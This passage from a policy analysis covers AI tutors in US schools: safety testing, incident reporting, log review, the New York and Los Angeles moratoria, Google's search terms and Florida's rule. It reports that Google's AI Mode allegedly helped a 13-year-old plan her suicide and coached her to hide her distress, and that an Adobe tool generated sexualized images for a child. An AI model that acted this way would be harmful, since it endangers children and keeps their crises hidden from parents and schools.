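There is much less evidence that districts share test results. The registries in New York and California hold agreements, and the information Mote describes in Ohio's repository does not include how an AI tutor answers a distressed child. New York City declined to release its survey of how schools use AI. It posts some vendors' privacy information for parents but warns that this is not a list of approved vendors (New York City Public Schools' *Supplemental Information for Parents About DOE Agreements With Outside Entities*). A coalition advising the city is due to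 deliver policy recommendations in April 2027, and it would be useful to include results from the five pilots. Technology directors may also share findings privately, but that would be less help to a rural superintendent who doesn't know any of them.

Privacy agreements are easier to share than test results because another district can sign the same form. Publishing a bad test result could lead to a dispute with the vendor, and a district that published a good one could be embarrassed if the tutor later harmed a child. Test results will therefore probably remain much harder to find than privacy agreements. This forecast will be wrong if, by the end of 2028, at least ten of the 100 largest districts have published the questions and results from a safety evaluation of an AI tutor.

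### What only a local trial can find

Shared tests can't entirely replace local trials. Janice Mak of Arizona State University told Stateline about a middle school teacher who was piloting an AI tool and noticed that it misread English learners or penalized them unfairly. A test in a district with few English learners could easily miss that problem.

The effect on learning can also vary with students' age. Duval County, Florida, bought AI tutoring under a contract that tied part of the vendor's payment to results. Mote cites a study of 2,000 students there, in which second-graders who got the tutoring were 28 percentage points more likely to reach proficiency in English. Older students used it for the same amount of time but showed no effect. A district that bought the tutor for sixth-graders because of the second-grade result would probably have been disappointed. Vital City's *What a Better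 Public School AI Policy Would Look Like* argues that New York's new rules leave teachers and students too little room for rigorous experiments of this kind.

Local trials don't require every district to repeat the expensive test, however. One organization could test what is the same everywhere, such as the tutor's answers about suicide, and each district could spend a day checking its own settings, languages and grades. If a local check costs $500, again an assumption, the totals look like this:

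| Arrangement for 1,000 districts | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Every district runs the full test | $20,000,000 |
| One full test, with shared results | $20,000 |
| One full test, plus a local check in every district | $520,000 |

Districts would learn more from their local checks if they combined the results. One district can't learn much from 30 questions. But if 1,000 districts each asked the same version of a tutor 30 different questions and found no failures in the 30,000 answers, they could estimate that the tutor fails on fewer than about one in 10,000 similar questions. Each district would spend an hour on the test, at two minutes a question. Somebody would have to collect the answers, make sure that graders applied the same standard, and publish any failures.

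## Finding failures after a tool is in use

An AI tutor that fails once in 10,000 conversations will pass almost any test a district can run, so children will be the first to encounter many of its faults. The district can learn of these faults through incident reports, which record harmful or wrong outputs and go to someone who can act on them. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, would also collect reports of events that could have caused harm but didn't. They cite a theory of industrial accidents, which holds that severe failures in complex systems are inevitable over time, and they doubt that audits before release can prevent all of them.

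### A report that reached the vendor

In December 2025, fourth graders at Delevan Drive Elementary School in Los Angeles had to make a cover for a book report on Pippi Longstocking. One girl described the character's red hair, braids and long stockings to Adobe Express for Education, a design program her teacher had provided. It produced sexualized images of women in lingerie and bikinis. LAist's *AI images scandalized a California elementary school* reports that her father, Jody Hughes, contacted other parents, who got similar results on their own school-issued Chromebooks. Days later, a parents' group told the school board that it opposed further use of the software. Adobe says it made changes within 24 hours of hearing about the incident.

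Few reports are likely to spread as easily as this one, because anyone could see that the images were wrong, the fault was easy to repeat, and Hughes knew other parents who would try it. Adobe could presumably fix the software for every school at once, but schools that never heard of the problem would not have known to ask whether their students had seen such images.

### Where reports stop

Many failures are harder to see. A child who asks an AI tutor about fractions usually doesn't understand them yet, so it is hard for her to spot a wrong explanation. Adults miss errors too. Mote told the Senate about research from the Wharton business school in which people accepted a chatbot's deliberately wrong answers 80% of the time, while their confidence rose by nearly 12%.

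A child who does notice may keep quiet, especially if the conversation was about sex or drugs, or began as an attempt to get out of homework. Mote also cites a 2025 survey by Linewize, a monitoring software company, in which 60% of American schools reported that students were confiding in chatbots rather than in teachers or parents. Those students seem unlikely to tell an adult when the chatbot gives bad advice.

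A teacher who hears about a wrong answer will often correct it for the student and carry on with the lesson, leaving no record. Parents may not know whom to tell. New York City Public Schools advises families with concerns about AI tools to contact the school, its leadership team or the local education council, but its page for families doesn't name anyone who handles faulty answers. A principal who receives a complaint may not know that students can use the tool. Education Week reported that Michael Martin, a high school principal in Plymouth, Ohio, learned from a news story that Google had opened Gemini to students of all ages. Google had announced the plan in a blog post.

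The district then has to work out whether an odd reply was a one-off or a sign of a fault in the product. An AI tutor can answer the same question differently each time, so a technician who asks the question once and gets a good answer may close the case. A screenshot showing the date and the earlier messages would help, but many families won't think to save one.

Even a precise warning from an expert can go unanswered. Chris Whiteley, a former AllHere engineer, says he told the Los Angeles district, its inspector general and state education officials how the Ed chatbot handled student data, and got no response. According to LA School Report, investigators interviewed him on 2 July 2024, one day after the news site The 74 published his allegations.

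If the report reaches the vendor, the company may be able to fix only part of the problem. A small company that rents its model can add a filter or rewrite the tutor's hidden instructions within hours. But if the fault is in the model itself, the company has to persuade the model's developer to correct it.

### An alert about the child

A school can also detect a child's crisis without learning that an AI product may have contributed to it. In early November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Charlotte, North Carolina, sued Google. *Emma v. Google* (2026), published by the family's lawyers at EdTech Law Center, alleges that the girl, whom they call Emma, began heavily using AI Mode, a chatbot inside Google Search, on her school Chromebook in December 2025 and was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it by March. The chatbot allegedly told her that she had several severe mental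 disorders, helped her plan her suicide and funeral, and coached her to hide her distress.

A student's school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT but not Google Search, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026). Google told reporters that it was reviewing the claims and that Search's AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm.

On 17 March the school's monitoring software flagged a document titled "Funeral". Emma's mother logged in to her account and saw her writing a farewell letter, and her father intervened. BNN Bloomberg reports that the school warned the parents, but the parents' lawyers say the warning came from a counsellor who had left the school nine months earlier and was still receiving its alerts because someone had set up the software wrongly. If so, the alert reached the parents only because a former employee was still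 reading the school's messages.

The monitoring software detected what Emma wrote in a document, after months of conversations that her parents say they knew nothing about. The complaint alleges that Google gives adults with ordinary accounts full transcripts of their AI chats but withholds them for student accounts, so schools and parents can't see them.

The same week, Google announced a change that it may have planned before the lawsuit. *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* (McNeal, 2026) reports that from next year Google will turn off AI tools for school students unless administrators turn them on, but schools that restrict the tools will also lose Google Search. Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Google still won't let schools turn off AI in search altogether.

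### Who found the known failures

| Case | Who found the problem | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualized images in Los Angeles, 2025 | A fourth grader and her father | Adobe says it made changes within a day |
| Alleged misuse of data by the Ed chatbot, 2024 | An engineer who had worked for the vendor | Investigators interviewed him after press coverage |
| Emma's alleged conversations with AI Mode, 2026 | Her parents, after monitoring software flagged a document | Her parents sued Google |
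| A human-like chatbot in Bend, Oregon, 2026 | Parents | The vendor withdrew it from students |

In Bend, parents objected to the design of a MagicSchool chatbot, which had a human-like persona, rather than to a wrong answer. The company kept the chatbot for teachers but gave students a version with a neutral, robotic voice, according to OPB's *Bend parents protested an AI chatbot* (2026). Parent groups had also gathered more than a thousand signatures in about three weeks for a letter about screens and student-facing AI. School leaders defended the original chatbot even after the company had replaced it for students.

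School board members sometimes learn that a product contains AI only after they have approved it. LAist reports that most members of San Diego's school board approved a curriculum without knowing that it included an AI grading tool, which came to light in 2024.

No district in these cases found the problem by checking what the AI produced. But the cases are few, and they became public partly because they went badly. A teacher who emails a vendor about a wrong answer and gets a quick correction doesn't make the news. Teachers may well find most ordinary faults, as one did when a tool misread English learners, but nobody collects enough of their reports to know.

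### Why one district sees so little

Suppose a district has 1,000 students who each hold two conversations a week with an AI tutor, or 72,000 in a 36-week school year. Assume that one conversation in 50,000 goes badly wrong. These rates and the ones below are all assumptions, since nobody has measured them. The district should expect 72,000/50,000 = 1.44 failures a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is:

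1 − e<sup>−1.44</sup> = 76%

The district would rarely hear about these failures. Suppose a child notices 40% of failures and tells an adult about a quarter of those. The adult reports 40% of what the child mentions, and the district recognizes half of those reports as product faults. The district would then get usable reports of only 2% of failures, which is about 0.03 reports a year, or one every 35 years. If 500 such districts pooled their reports, they would expect about 14 a year.

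| Assumptions | Failures in one district | Reports in one district | Reports from 500 districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure in 50,000, 2% reported | 1.44 | 0.03 | 14 |
| Only 0.5% reported | 1.44 | 0.007 | 4 |
| 20% reported | 1.44 | 0.3 | 144 |
| One failure in 500 | 144 | 3 | 1,440 |
| One failure in 5 million | 0.014 | 0.0003 | 0.14 |
| Full log review that finds 90% of failures | 1.44 | 1.3 | 648 |

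All figures are per year, and each row below the first changes one assumption. Pooling adds little when faults are frequent. If one conversation in 500 fails, a district gets about three reports a year on its own. Pooling also stops working when faults are extremely rare. If one conversation in 5 million fails, 500 districts together would wait about seven years for a single report, and pooling across nearly all of the country's public school students would produce only 14 a year.

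Large districts have less need for a pool. At the original rates, a district of about 35,000 students would expect one report a year, and a district the size of New York City's would expect 24. Small districts would gain the most from pooling, but they have the fewest staff to set it up.

A district that has every conversation reviewed can find most of its failures alone, but a pool of districts would find a new fault sooner. If an update caused one failure in 50,000 conversations, a single district would take an average of 28 school weeks to find the first one. The 500 districts together would find three or four every school day.

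A pool works less well if its members use different products. If the 500 districts were split equally among ten tutors, each tutor would average between one and two reports a year, too few to show a pattern. The pool would also collect mistaken complaints. If each district sent two a year, someone would have to find the 14 real reports among about 1,000 mistaken ones. Checking them all at 20 minutes each would take about 340 hours a year, a part-time job for one person.

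### Reading the conversations

Log review means checking stored conversations for failures that nobody reported. The vendor is best placed to do this because it usually holds the conversations from every district that uses its product and can compare the tutor's replies before and after an update. But it also has a commercial reason to say little about what it finds.

A company can find dangerous conversations without telling the people who could act on them. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI said the suspect had earlier described gun violence to ChatGPT. According to AI Incident Database's *Teachers*, OpenAI's systems had reportedly flagged the chats for review, and the company had banned the account but not alerted the police.

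Tools for schools often check what students write for signs of danger. Kira Learning's *AI Companion* says that teachers can read students' chats and that the software notifies them if a student mentions abuse, self-harm or a plan to hurt someone. Those notifications would not catch a friendly but wrong explanation of fractions from the AI. Education Week reported that the monitoring company Securly judged 80% of students' AI interactions appropriate for school, and that the learning scientist Jeremy Roschelle wondered whether the AI's responses had helped or hindered students' understanding. To answer his question, reviewers would have to assess what the AI wrote.

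A district can do some of this itself if its contract gives it the logs. Reading all 72,000 conversations at a minute each would take 1,200 hours. A random 1% sample would take 12 hours. It would have a 76% chance of including a failure that happens once in 500 conversations, but only about a 1.4% chance of including one that happens once in 50,000. A small sample can therefore show whether a tutor often gives away answers, but it will probably miss rare dangerous advice.

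A language model could screen every conversation and pass the suspicious ones to a person. If it caught 90% of failures and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 ordinary conversations, staff would have about 73 conversations to read a year, perhaps a day's work. Finding the one or two real failures among them would be worth that day. However, the screening model may have the same faults as the tutor.

The staff who read the logs would need training. Mote cites survey findings that 65% of teachers are responsible for following up on alerts about students, while only 31% have received formal guidance on handling monitored data privately and securely.

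An outside auditor, paid by a state or a group of districts, could apply one standard to several vendors and would have less reason than a vendor to hide bad results. Districts' contracts with vendors would have to give the auditor access, and under FERPA the districts would normally have to keep control of the student records.

Any of these reviews reduces children's privacy, because more people read what the children thought they were telling a machine. Removing names helps only partly, since a student who writes about her mother's arrest may still be easy to identify in a small town. Stored conversations can also leak, as the flagged documents did in Vancouver, Washington, or be stolen, as PowerSchool's records were.

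Deleting logs quickly limits the damage from a breach but also destroys evidence that the tool failed. A district could have software screen every conversation, keep the flagged ones for a year and delete the rest after 60 days. If a parent complained in May about a January conversation that the software had missed, the district would no longer have it to check. That loss is probably acceptable, because keeping every child's conversations for years would expose far more children to a breach than it would help.

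### What pilots and hospitals report

Aviation created its best-known shared reporting system after a 1974 crash. A TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about the approach. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

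Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and other aviation workers on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA has no power to punish pilots, and it removes names before it shares its findings. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. NASA warns that voluntary reports can't show how often a problem occurs, because many people never send one.

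Reporting has worked less well for medical devices. In 1986 Congress's audit office found that hospitals reported fewer than 1% of device problems to the Food and Drug Administration, and that they were less likely to report the more serious ones. A 1990 law required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. The agency now receives more than two million device reports a year, most of them from manufacturers, but it still warns that the reports are incomplete and can't be used to establish how common a problem is.

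Schools would probably be no better at reporting failures than hospitals were in 1986. A 10-year-old often can't tell that an answer is wrong and gains nothing by reporting it, whereas a pilot knows what a normal flight looks like and gains some protection by reporting a mistake. The assumed 2% reporting rate may therefore be too high. At 0.5%, even 500 districts together would get only about four reports a year.

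AI failures are also harder to explain. In slides for a federal workshop on AI incidents, Carnegie Mellon University (2026) offers as a model the way aviation systematically collects, investigates and shares reports. It also notes that an AI system's behaviour depends closely on where and how people use it, and that investigators struggle to work out causes from what they can observe. A report that an AI tutor gave dangerous advice is of limited use unless it includes the model version and settings.

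Experience with medical devices suggests giving vendors much of the duty to report failures, since they can search their own logs. But a company that has to report only the failures it knows about has a reason not to look, much as CIPA's penalty for "knowingly" failing to filter gives districts a reason not to test. A reporting duty would work better if vendors also had to review their logs. Aviation's waiver suggests protecting the people who report, too. A teacher whose class used an unapproved chatbot probably won't report its bad advice if doing so could lead to discipline.

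### Where a district can report a failure

As of early December 2026, the United States appears to have no shared channel for reporting failures of AI in schools. A district can write to the vendor, and technology directors can warn colleagues they know, but a small district elsewhere has no regular way to hear about these reports.

Public catalogues of AI incidents rely heavily on news coverage. AI Incident Database's *Educators* lists the collapse of Ed, unreliable detectors of AI writing, and teachers accused of using AI to make sexual images of students. It does not list a harmful answer from a school's AI tutor. In July 2026, AI Incident Database's *Adobe* listed only one incident, an altered photograph of an Australian lawmaker. The absence of the Los Angeles book cover is weak evidence of a gap, because the case may have been filed elsewhere in the database or added later.

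The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor. The OECD's *US School AI Surveillance Sparks Privacy Breach* (2025) is an AI-written summary of the Vancouver leak. Researchers can use such catalogues to study past failures, but a district needs to learn about a fault before the press reports it.

Proposals for a national system for reporting AI failures date back to at least 2024, when Croxton, Robusto and colleagues asked Congress in *Message Incoming* (2024) to create a voluntary hub for such reports. In December 2025 the Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, was still calling for a national database, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Mote proposed a federal office to run a National Child-AI Safety in Schools Lab. She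 described the lab's work as evaluating products and publishing safety guides, but it could also receive incident reports.

Other proposals aim to alert adults when a child is in danger. *Safeguarding Students from AI Companions* (2026), from the education policy group ExcelinEd, recommends monitoring and reporting requirements for companion chatbots if minors are allowed to use them. The EDSAFE AI Alliance, which Mote leads, wants vendors to help schools meet their legal duty to report when a student tells a companion chatbot about self-harm or violence, according to Government Technology. Such rules could get help to a child like Emma sooner, but other districts might still not learn that the product had given dangerous advice.

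A state could set up a system for reporting incidents without waiting for Congress. New York's regional technology centres already help districts share privacy agreements, and they could collect incident reports through a one-page form. The form would record the product, the date, the student's grade level, both sides of the conversation and whether anyone could reproduce the AI's answer. The centres would need staff to remove personal details, contact the vendor and warn other districts.

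Until states or vendors build something like this, parents, journalists and lawyers will probably continue to uncover most serious failures. This forecast would be wrong if districts or vendors found more than half of the first 20 serious school AI failures to become public after 2026 by reviewing logs.

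## Blocking AI tools and reversing the block

A district that distrusts a product can block students from using it on school equipment. The country's two largest districts have blocked generative AI this way twice. They lifted the first block within months, and the second is still in force.

### The ChatGPT blocks of 2022 and 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Los Angeles blocked it in December. New York City blocked it on district devices and networks in January 2023, and Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon did the same, according to *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). Many people feared that students would use the chatbot to do their assignments.

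By May 2023, New York's schools chancellor, David Banks, was ready to "embrace" ChatGPT's potential. The Los Angeles school board approved the contract for the Ed chatbot in June, and in August the superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, said the district was considering a more permissive policy. The district later let students aged 13 and over use AI under supervision after they completed a lesson on digital citizenship.

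Districts could easily impose and lift these blocks because they covered one product with its own web address. The blocks also did not stop students from using the product on a laptop at home, where most homework gets done.

### New York's moratorium

A moratorium is a temporary ban, usually meant to give officials time to write longer-term rules. New York adopted one after its draft guidelines of March 2026 drew a backlash. The draft had put almost all student use of AI in a "yellow" category, which left the decision to individual teachers. After the backlash, Chancellor Kamar Samuels admitted that the draft "missed the mark".

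On 2 September, he and Mayor Zohran Mamdani barred student-facing generative AI from preschool through eighth grade for the 2026–27 school year. The ban covers nearly 600,000 students, or two-thirds of enrolment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office. Companion chatbots are banned in every grade. The AI ban adds little for the youngest children because the same policy bars individual screen time before third grade.

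High schools have more freedom. Up to 50,000 students, about 17% of the city's high schoolers, can each join one of five pilots, with at most five classes per school. Quill, which supports close reading, takes 15 minutes a week. Intel's program, in which students design AI projects for problems in their communities, takes one class period. Career courses may also use AI under a teacher's supervision. Every high school student must complete two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and where it goes wrong.

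The ban exempts assistive technology in a student's disability plan, which the district must provide by law. It also exempts tools that students learning English need, such as an app the city built to help them communicate with teachers. Staff may use AI to plan lessons but not to grade work, monitor behaviour or decide which students move up a grade, according to New York City Public Schools.

Officials justified the ban mainly by what they consider appropriate for young children and by feedback from families and teachers. The announcement cites no study of AI's effects on the city's students and no results from the 2023 block. Mamdani said the city would spend the year studying the technology's impacts. The moratorium is a precaution, and a reasonable one when evidence is scarce, but it isn't evidence that the 38 products whose AI features the city said it was disabling had harmed anyone.

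Chalkbeat reported that officials set out no clear enforcement mechanism, and Mamdani conceded that much of the work would fall to teachers and principals. The city says it will stop using a product if the vendor can't turn off its AI features, but it has not explained how it will check that they are off. Michael Mulgrew, who leads the city's teachers' union, worried that schools would have to work out after the fact whether their software complied.

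### The Los Angeles block

On the same day, Los Angeles school board members learned that their own district had gone further and blocked generative AI for all students on district devices until further notice. Two senior officials told them about the block at the first meeting of the board's AI committee. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that administrators had imposed it on their own authority, in the spirit of the board's June vote to limit screen time. That vote had set no limits on AI but had created the committee to recommend some.

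Kelly Gonez, who chairs the committee, had thought the previous year's policy still applied. Her colleague Nick Melvoin did not object to the block but expressed "some discomfort" that the board had not authorized it. Parents who had come to demand a moratorium changed their speeches on the spot to thank the district.

The block covers an estimated 378,000 students in all grades, but teachers can still use AI. The district enforces the block mostly through software. Dale explains in *LAUSD students barred from AI use, in a surprise to school board* that a web filter made by Lightspeed stops students from opening any site or app in its AI category on a district Chromebook, and a similar tool covers tablets. The filter also works on a student's own computer if the student signs in to a district profile. The district cannot stop students from using AI on their own computers if they don't sign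 in, and no district policy forbids it.

Los Angeles's rule is easier to enforce than New York's, but the district's elected board had no say in it. The committee plans to meet until April 2027 and then recommend a policy for the board to vote on. Gonez has said she doesn't necessarily expect the pause to last forever. The district will more likely than not let at least some high school students use AI again in 2027–28, since it allowed this before and New York allows it now. New York's ban for younger children looks more likely to last. Parents in both cities have organized since 2023, and Mills Rodrigo expects them to fight any rollback.

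### What a district can switch off

| Control | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Account settings | A service such as Gemini, for students signed in to school accounts | Other companies' products; personal accounts |
| Web filter | Sites and apps in the filter's AI category | AI inside a page the school allows; sites in the wrong category |
| Vendor's own switch | AI features in software the district licenses | Features the vendor can't remove or doesn't regard as AI |
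| Browser plug-in | AI summaries on a page of search results | Browsers without the plug-in; redesigned pages it no longer recognizes |

Account settings are the easiest control to use, but the vendor sets the defaults. In August 2026, Google (2026) announced that the Gemini tab in Google Classroom, its program for assignments, would be on by default for students of all ages unless an administrator had already turned it off. A district that missed the notice could therefore have given first-graders access to a chatbot without deciding to.

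Search is harder to control because Google's AI Overview, a written summary, appears above the ordinary results on the same page and at the same web address. A filter that works by address has to allow both or block both. Los Angeles at first told students not to interact with the summaries. This was a weak safeguard because, as Klein (2026) notes in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, students can't easily "unsee" an answer. AI Mode, Google's separate search chatbot, is easier to turn off, and both cities have done so for students.

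Deciding what counts as generative AI is also difficult. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, told Klein that some predictive text now uses it. Design tools such as Canva, some translation apps and some programs that read text aloud use it too. Lee expects odd cases that the rules did not foresee. A website that a student opens for research may also contain unlabeled AI-written text, which no setting will remove.

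Then there are phones, which many teenagers already use to open tools that their school has blocked.

### Google's terms for search

Google will turn Gemini and Search off by default for school students early in 2027, under terms it announced in early November 2026. Administrators can turn on Search without Gemini, but Search will include AI Overview and AI Mode, according to LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* (2026). Chris Phillips, who runs Google's education business, said schools that want AI off "have the choice to not have Search on at all".

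Google says search and AI are too deeply integrated to separate, and that its new version of Search will guide students through problems step by step instead of giving quick answers. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, called the integration a business choice and pointed out that the search engine DuckDuckGo lets people opt out of AI. His argument is more convincing because districts themselves have since removed the AI summaries. Hundreds of Google employees also signed a petition asking the company to let schools turn off AI and keep Search.

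Fairfax County, Virginia, developed a plug-in that removes the summaries. In Los Angeles, parents complained at a committee meeting on Friday 13 November, and by Monday the summaries had disappeared from school devices. The district made no announcement, but it told Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey that the suspension was temporary (*As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI*, 2026). It was probably using another company's software to block the summaries. *NYC schools’ standoff with Google over AI raises prospect of no search* (Gould, 2026) reported that the summaries were still appearing in New York in early November, two months into the moratorium, and that the city had asked Google to disable them.

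### The case for a moratorium

Supporters of blocking argue that companies gave children AI products before anyone had shown the products were safe, and tests of Google's products support this claim. Common Sense Media's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* describes a school version of Gemini that treated a sixth-grader and a high school senior alike and missed signs of psychosis and mania. Administrators who turned it on could not stop students from using it to discuss their mental health. Google's AI search features completed all the homework testers gave them. When testers using a child's account disclosed substance abuse, AI Mode offered a hotline or medical referral 77% of the time and AI Overview did so 63% of the time, according to PBS's *Google's AI search features pose unacceptable risk to children, new report finds*.

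Some evidence also suggests that AI can reduce learning. The Turkish students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot had lower exam scores, but the version that gave hints did not lower scores. The experiment therefore supports a ban on general chatbots more strongly than a ban on carefully designed tutors. New York's rule for younger grades covers both kinds of tool.

The other main argument for a ban is that it puts pressure on vendors. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who leads a group that campaigns for caution about AI in schools, told Klein that restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features. Google's change of policy on Gemini gives her claim some support. The company switched Gemini on for students in August, then promised in November to switch it off by default. Google attributes the change to requests from schools for more control. The bans in New York and Los Angeles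 came between the two announcements and probably contributed, though Google made no concessions on search.

### The case against

A ban also takes away helpful tools. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's schools, told Axios that technology has many benefits for students with special needs and those learning English, and that schools "shouldn't throw that out". As written, New York's exemptions meet much of this objection. But they don't help struggling readers who have no disability plan and speak English at home, some of whom may have been using the reading tutor Amira until the moratorium.

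New York's choice of grades is also debatable. In Duval County, Florida, AI tutoring seemed to help second-graders but not older students. A single study of one product is weak evidence for setting policy, and New York might not ban the kind of tutoring Duval used. But if New York wanted to learn whether AI helps young readers, it needed to include some in its pilots.

Richard Buery, who runs the Robin Hood Foundation, an anti-poverty charity in New York, objected to a blanket ban "without exceptions". The ban does have exceptions, but he was right that schools had to rearrange their plans eight days before classes began. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor, sees a good argument for turning off the most problematic features, but she would rather let schools or communities decide than impose one rule on a district as varied as Los Angeles.

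Opponents can also argue that a block moves AI use to places where no teacher can see it. A student who would have asked a supervised tutor for a hint may ask ChatGPT for the answer at home. Students whose only computer belongs to the school lose access altogether, while their classmates use AI on their phones. This objection is strongest for high school students and weakest for first-graders, few of whom would look for a chatbot on their own.

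### Measuring the effects

The best available figures on whether blocks work come from Common Sense Media's spring 2026 survey, which predates the moratoria. Among teenagers who used AI for schoolwork, about a quarter had got round a school block on their own device, and another 18% had encountered a block but hadn't got round it. These figures probably understate the effect of blocks, because they exclude students whom a block stopped from using AI at all. They also don't show whether the students who didn't get round a block learned more.

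That question will be hard to answer with test scores because both cities introduced screen-time limits in the same year as their AI bans. If reading scores rise in spring 2027, nobody will know which rule was responsible. The 2023 blocks would also be hard to study because they were short and didn't restrict use at home.

New York could use its high schools, which have no screen-time guidelines, to better test whether AI tools help students learn. If more schools apply for a pilot than the city can accept, it could choose among them by lottery, then compare students' writing or maths scores at the chosen and unchosen schools on a test taken without AI. The city currently reviews applications case by case, and schools that apply may already have keener teachers, so simply comparing pilot schools with the rest could make the tools look better than they are.

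### Large districts and small ones

New York and Los Angeles together teach about 1.2 million students, or 2.5% of the national total, which is enough for a vendor to notice. TechSpot's *Chicago schools tell Google they'd rather lose Search* (2026) describes a third large district willing to give up Google Search. Merod's *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (2026) quotes Gonez calling Google's terms an effort to "hold school districts hostage".

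A district's bargaining power depends on how easily it can leave. Jack Kelanic, the Los Angeles district's chief information officer, said it could change its default search engine "literally overnight". Replacing its laptops, documents and assignments would take longer. New York has 1.3 million Chromebooks, and Clancy, who wants the city to gradually stop relying on Google, admits that a complete break would be incredibly difficult. Losing a dispute over search would therefore do Google less harm than a complete break would do the districts.

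Naveed Hasan, who sits on the panel that votes on New York's education contracts, suggested that contracts limit how much a company can change a product mid-contract. New York might be large enough to get such a clause. A district of 1,000 students, or 0.002% of national enrolment, would have to accept the standard terms or join a larger group.

Smaller districts can still use the controls that vendors provide. Amanda Kordeliski, who directs libraries and instructional technology in Norman, Oklahoma, told K-12 Dive that many of her colleagues around the country had stopped students from conversing with Google's search chatbot on school devices. *Google says schools must use AI or lose search* (Mongelli, 2026) reports that some Long Island districts are pressing for more control over students' access to AI. A small district can change its search engine as fast as Los Angeles can, and on far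 fewer machines, but it usually lacks a programmer to write and maintain a plug-in.

Once Google's new default takes effect, Search will stop working for students in any district that does nothing. An administrator with many other duties will probably turn it back on, AI included, because that takes minutes. Most small districts that use Chromebooks will probably have done this by June 2027. They would be more likely to keep the AI blocked if Fairfax, or another district with its own programmers, gave them a working plug-in for free.

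## State and national rules compared with local control

A state can tell districts what to decide, review products for them or regulate vendors directly, and a national government can do the same for a whole country. Florida has gone further than most states. Its new rule keeps the basic design of CIPA, the federal web-filter law, but requires far more of districts.

### How Florida got its rule

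Since 2023, the Florida Legislature's *Chapter 2023-36* (2023) has required every district to adopt an internet safety policy and keep students off social media on school networks. In 2026, Governor Ron DeSantis wanted the state to regulate AI, but the legislature failed to pass a bill to do so, according to WGCU's *New requirement given to Florida's schools* (2026). The state education department then proposed adding AI to the safety policies. The state Board of Education approved the change on 16 September 2026, according to WLRN's *Florida approves statewide AI rules for K-12 schools and colleges* (2026). Districts and charter schools have until 1 July 2027 to comply.

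The rule is stricter than the failed bill, SB 482, in some respects. The Miami Herald reported that the bill would have let parents opt their children out of AI tools, whereas the rule requires a parent to opt in before a child can use one. A Florida Senate (2026) amendment to the bill said that schools and vendors would not have to keep transcripts, while the rule requires records to be kept for at least 30 days. But the amendment would also have banned AI tools below a certain grade, while the rule lets children of any age use them.

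### The rule clause by clause

The version of the Florida Department of Education's *Internet Safety Policy* that went to the board covers generative AI that a school makes available to students for instruction, tutoring, practice, feedback or assignments. It does not cover ChatGPT on a student's own phone. The AI answers in Google Search are harder to classify, because a school provides the search engine but may not regard it as a teaching tool. A district that did not regard it as one would leave out the product at the centre of the Charlotte lawsuit.

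| Subject | What the district's policy must do | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | Give plain-language notice of each approved tool; let a child use it only if a parent opts in; offer a comparable tool without AI | What counts as comparable |
| Pre-kindergarten to grade 5 | Add a review of whether the content suits the children's age | Whether anyone tests the replies |
| Quality | Ensure that tools are accurate, transparent, viewpoint neutral and accessible | How accurate, and who measures it |
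| Monitoring | Bar undisclosed monitoring, social scoring and psychological profiling | Monitoring that the district discloses |
| Schoolwork | Address plagiarism and how students show their own mastery | Whether a tutor may complete homework |
| Staff | Train teachers and administrators in risks and limitations | How much training |
| Effectiveness | Review evidence on learning; make vendors disclose independent studies and known instructional limitations | How good the evidence must be |
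| Transparency | Publish a list of approved tools; report tools, grades, subjects and time spent to the state | Failures |
| Records | Keep students' interactions for at least 30 days | Whether staff read any of them |
| Data | Bar vendors from selling student data or using it to train commercial models | How the district checks |

Other clauses require the tools to supplement teachers' judgement and to comply with state laws on discrimination and student privacy. All of these conditions apply whether or not the district formally adopted the tool as teaching material. This is sensible because schools start using so much software without a formal decision.

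The opt-in will probably change classrooms the most. Suppose 90% of parents agree to an AI tutor, independently of one another. The chance that all the parents in a class of 25 agree is 0.9<sup>25</sup>, or about 7%, so nearly every teacher who used the tutor would have to run an alternative beside it. Some will decide the tutor isn't worth the trouble. The opt-in could therefore slow the spread of AI tutors even where most parents want them. It does less to make the tutors safe, because the notice to parents gives the tool's name and describes how it interacts with students, but not how it performed in any test.

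Florida's accuracy clause is the hardest to meet because it tells districts to "ensure" the accuracy of software that generates a new reply each time. The FCC declined to make districts certify even that their web filters were effective. Without a test or an acceptable error rate, most districts will probably ask the vendor for an assurance and keep it on file.

The rule also limits how cautious districts can be, since a lack of independent studies "may not, by itself, preclude approval". Read literally, this means a district can't reject an AI tutor just because nobody has independently evaluated it. That protects new products, which can't have long-term studies yet, but it seems to conflict with local policies like the Parabola Center's, which would require independent evidence before students use a product.

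Florida bars districts from deploying AI that simulates friendship or uses human-like features to keep a student talking. The ban also covers AI designed to meet students' "social or emotional needs", which would appear to include wellness chatbots such as Alongside, even though Alongside has clinicians and alerts school staff. If so, a district would have to give up such a product even if it found it helpful.

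### Florida's rule beside CIPA

| | CIPA | Florida's AI rule |
|---|---|---|
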